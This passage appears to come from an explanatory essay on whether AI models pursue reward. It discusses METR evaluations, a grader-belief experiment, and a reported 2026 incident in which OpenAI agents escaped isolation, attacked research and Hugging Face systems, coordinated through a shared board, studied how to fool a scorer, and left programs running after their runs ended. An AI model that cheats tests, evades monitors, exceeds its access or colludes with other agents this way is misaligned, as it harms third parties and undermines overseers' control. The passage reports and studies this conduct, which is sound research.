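| As a success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that would be most informative, so it doesn't solve the problem. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and judged from other evidence that the model's abilities were not significantly beyond those of its best competitors.

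The results show that the model often took an illegitimate route to a good score, but not that it cared about the score. A model that had learned to cheat on similar tasks in training might do so from habit, just as the warehouse program keeps stacking parcels on shelf A after the reward has moved. METR adds that the prompts and the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. METR was mainly measuring ability, so it didn't try to separate these explanations.

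METR found it reassuring that the misconduct was so obvious, since OpenAI had detected and reported it. METR would be more worried if a later model misbehaved much less, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. Cohen's argument about agents that expect to be caught has the same difficulty. METR could not rule out that a model had learned to avoid detection by testing the finished model alone, and would have needed deep access to OpenAI's internal systems to do so.

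### Tests of whether a model sides with its grader

To find out whether a model aims at reward, researchers need cases in which the grader rewards something other than what the user wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) created such cases by training models on invented documents, which changed the models' beliefs about what the grader rewards so that it conflicted with what users or developers want. They then measured how often the models did what the grader was said to reward and how often they did what users or developers want.

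Suppose that users want short answers, but the model reads that the grader prefers long ones. A model that has only learned to write short answers should keep writing them, while one that aims at the grader's approval should switch to long answers, even though no one has yet rewarded it for one. The test distinguishes a habit produced by past reward from behaviour that depends on a belief about future reward, which neither the self-grading experiment nor METR's evaluation could do.

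The tendency to side with the grader rose during reinforcement training. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research also compared the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b with a version that had learned reward hacking in training. The average shift in behaviour towards the grader's supposed preference was 33% in the ordinary model and 86% in the reward-hacking one.

This is much better evidence that models aim at reward than a high rate of cheating is. It also counts against the expectation that training produces only habits that happened to earn reward. However, it does not meet Turner's criteria for refuting his prediction. The 86% isn't comparable with his 70% threshold because it measures a shift in behaviour and comes from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to hack. His criteria also require a model to try to influence the reward signal itself, and writing what its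 grader likes is not an attempt to do that.

The test also does not show why a model sides with the grader. A model that valued reward for its own sake could respond to the documents in the same way as a schemer that wanted to protect its later plans, or a model that had learned the general rule "find out what the grader wants and do that" with no further purpose.

### What moved the agents in the Hugging Face incident

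The largest body of evidence about motives outside a designed experiment comes from a security incident in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), several OpenAI models got around the controls isolating them during internal cybersecurity evaluations. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI used only internally.

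OpenAI let outside researchers examine the agents' messages and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, shared a message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

Each agent was supposed to complete a task by one specified method. The benchmark's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be broken that way, and the agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. Within hours, the agents had worked out the answers by a method the rules did not allow. They believed an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and fail them, so they spent days trying to learn how it worked and how to fool it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI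 was not running such a check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

The agents were therefore seeking the approval of a grader that existed only in their beliefs. They delayed submitting an answer that would have passed because they expected this grader to reject it. That delay is consistent with aiming for the grader's approval, whereas a habit of submitting whatever answer had earned reward before would have led them to submit at once.

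METR also had a language model classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
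| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A way to reset the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Agents made about 60 of the attacks mainly to understand the scorer, and about 30 mainly to find solutions or earlier attempts. METR doesn't consider the two groups clearly distinct, because an agent could also study earlier attempts to learn about the scorer. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help and just hoped to find something useful.

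The incident is not a clean test of Turner's claim, because an agent with an impossible task could not choose to complete it and forgo the reward. It could only fail honestly or get a false pass. The agents generally preferred the false pass, even when they recognised that the attack was outside their task, but we can't infer from this what they would have done if the task had been possible.

The evidence also has weaknesses. Three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and received about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol and had no time to check the classifications in detail. About 5% of the agents involved were runs of that same model. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and could not rule out that it had misled the investigators. Turner's warning that written reasoning does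 not establish a motive also applies.

Some agents accepted a risk of failing their own task so that others could learn more about the scorer. One that still had a very large budget hesitated, then agreed after others urged it to go ahead, reasoning "Our own utility maybe already near zero." It believed that it had already disqualified itself by seeing its answer. If it expected a score of 0 whatever it did, it could help the others without lowering its own score, so its decision is only weak evidence that it counted the reward of other runs on the same weights.

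Another agent had proposed a way to collect information after a run ended, which other agents then tried, but it removed its own version minutes before it finished. It estimated the risk to its task at more than 10% and thought the others had little left to learn. We would expect this choice from an agent that gives its own run's score more weight than the other agents' scores.

Most agents nonetheless shared their discoveries with no clear benefit to themselves, and METR noticed none that tried to use others' work without contributing. They may have treated requests on the board as instructions. One researcher also told METR that the agents' training had sometimes included collaboration with other agents, though the investigators did not look into this. If that training rewarded joint results, it could have made the agents helpful without any concern for copies.

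The agents spoke of themselves as separate individuals rather than of the board as one self. They chose names, called each other "peers", and distinguished themselves even from duplicates running the same model on the same task. One wrote that its background program would help the others after the agent itself had exited, and called this altruistic. Some later added cryptographic signatures to their messages to prove who wrote them. Similarly, the untrained models in Hao and Ho's study almost never said that an identical deployment was themselves. The agent that started the message board also treated a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget as separate from itself. It gave the newcomer its notes so that the work could continue after its own run ended.
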